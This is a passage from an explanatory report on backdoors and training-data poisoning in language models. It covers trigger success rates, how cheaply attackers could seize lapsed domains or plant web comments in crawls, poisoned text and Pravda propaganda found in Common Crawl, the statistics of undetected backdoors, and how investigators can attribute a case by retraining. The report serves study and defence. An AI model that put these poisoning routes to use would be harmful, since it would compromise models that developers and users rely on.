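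Measured as a backdoor trigger, the Tibet prompt had an attack success rate of 27.2% and a false trigger rate of 19%. When Bullwinkel and colleagues deliberately trained a small model to write insecure code, the rates were about 88% and 15%. A weak or partly successful backdoor could produce results like R1's, but so could an accidental association, and output rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, developers who use the code are exposed to the same flaws.

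### How exposed public data is

Other studies measure whether an outsider could have altered the public datasets that models learn from. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. It also examines ten datasets that consist of links to images, some of them on lapsed domains. Buying some of those domains for $60 a year would have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset.

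The researchers then looked for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack, by searching for addresses that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they found a single match among the addresses they checked, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In another, LAION-400M, about 183 million of the 408 million images had changed within a year. They inspected a few thousand of the 4.2 million addresses involved and found nothing malicious. Because so many images change for harmless reasons, such a search could easily have missed a small attack.

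Six of the datasets have since added hashes of their images, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to the most popular download tool that checks them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Strict hash checks would also discard many images, most of them presumably harmless. Of the 3.3 million images in the smaller dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images.

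For text, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that an outsider's comment on a random web page ends up in a training set. Its researchers simulated the process without posting anything. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

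That is a small chance for any one page, but 0.13% of a web crawl is about twice Wikipedia's share of a typical pretraining dataset. Online advertisements gave attackers no way to insert text into the crawl, because the crawler never saved the ads' text.

### What has reached training data

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case from 2026 of an attacker planting a backdoor with a trigger in a widely released model. The closest evidence is of deliberately bad text in public data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Some of these tools trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and one, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate errors.

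In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl, and found one generated page. Its timestamp matched the archived copy's to the second, which shows that the page passed from a hostile website into a released dataset. The filters they tested checked a document's format but not whether it was correct. However, the researchers did not train any models on this material, which contains errors and nonsense rather than examples that pair a trigger with a target behaviour.

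Propaganda has also entered a model's training data. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) found about 40,000 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab also gave the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT. The model continued the article almost word for word, which is strong evidence that the text, or a copy of it, was in the training data.

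A page's presence in a web archive doesn't show that a model learned from it. In the same test, the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any of the nearly 10,000 pages that Common Crawl had stored from another Russian operation. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Most of the Pravda pages appeared after this model's training cutoff, so DFRLab could not test whether it had learned from them. Memorised propaganda is also not a backdoor, because it needs no trigger and the model may not repeat its claims in ordinary use.

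Investigators could run a similar test on the R1 case by giving DeepSeek's base model the opening of a file from Pliny's repository. If the model's continuation closely matched the rest of the file, the model had probably trained on it, although the match wouldn't show that the file had weakened the model's refusals.

### What the lack of known cases means

Counts of incidents are a poor guide to how common backdoors are, partly because they include things that aren't attacks. The OECD classified CrowdStrike's experiment as an "AI Incident" in its AI incident monitor, under the entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025). Another much-reported case, from July 2026, was a demonstration by the cybersecurity lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear, who had poisoned the model herself (Digital Trends, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*).

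Counts can also be far too low. Suppose *K* released models have a planted backdoor, and each has a chance *d* of becoming a publicly confirmed case. If the cases are independent, the chance that none becomes known is

(1 − *d*)ᴷ.

The value of *d* depends on more than the accuracy of a detector. Somebody has to examine the model, the backdoor has to be of a kind the detector can find, and the finder has to publish the result. Suppose that people scan 2% of released models, that half of the backdoors produce a fixed output, and that the scanner catches 88% of those, as Microsoft's did in its own tests. Even if every discovery becomes public, *d* is only

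0.02 × 0.5 × 0.88 ≈ 0.9%.

With 50 backdoored models in circulation, there would then be a 64% chance of no known cases. Someone who initially thought zero and 50 were equally likely should put the probability of zero at 1/(1 + 0.64), or 61%. If *d* were 20%, the chance of no known cases would be about one in 70,000, so their absence would be very reassuring. Outsiders can't run Microsoft's scanner on closed commercial models (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, 2026).

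None of this is evidence that many backdoors exist. In the formula, an absence of known cases always favours a smaller *K*, if only slightly. A detector's miss rate does not measure how often anyone plants a backdoor. Attackers may have had little reason to try, since jailbreaks and malicious model files are often easier. Estimating how common backdoors are would require a random sample of released models and a detector with known error rates on the kinds of backdoor that real attackers use, and neither is available.

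### How to attribute a suspected case

Attributing a case means showing that particular training examples caused the behaviour. Zhang, Rando and colleagues could do this because they trained clean models alongside the poisoned ones and counted a backdoor as persistent only if the two still differed after safety training. For a released model, an investigator would have to create this comparison, which takes the developer's cooperation, as the table shows.

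| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, run offline with control prompts | The cue changes the model's behaviour without any retrieval | Which examples taught it this |
| The training data, with a record of what the training program read | The suspect examples were in the data | Whether they had any effect |
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | When the behaviour first appeared | Whether other examples from the same period caused it |
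| A model retrained without the suspect examples | Whether the behaviour depends on them | Who wrote them, and why |

Retraining is the decisive test, but it takes the most compute. Checkpoints can reduce the amount needed. If the suspect examples entered only in the last 5% of training, the investigator can start from the checkpoint just before them and repeat that 5% twice, once with the examples and once without. If the examples were scattered through the pretraining data, the investigator has to repeat nearly the whole run. A smaller model would take less compute to retrain, but it might not learn the same behaviour.

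A fair comparison keeps everything else the same, including the later safety training. Because any change to the data can alter a model slightly, the investigator also needs a second control model, trained after removing an equal number of similar but unsuspected examples. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one CrowdStrike measured for Tibet, the investigator would need about 410 replies from each model. They would also need more than one training run of each kind to rule out random variation between runs.

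If the behaviour disappears only when the suspect examples are removed from the training data, the investigator has found the cause but not necessarily an attack. Pliny's repository could have affected R1 simply because DeepSeek collected public code. To show that somebody planted a backdoor, the investigator would also need evidence of intent, such as account records, edit histories or the author's statements.
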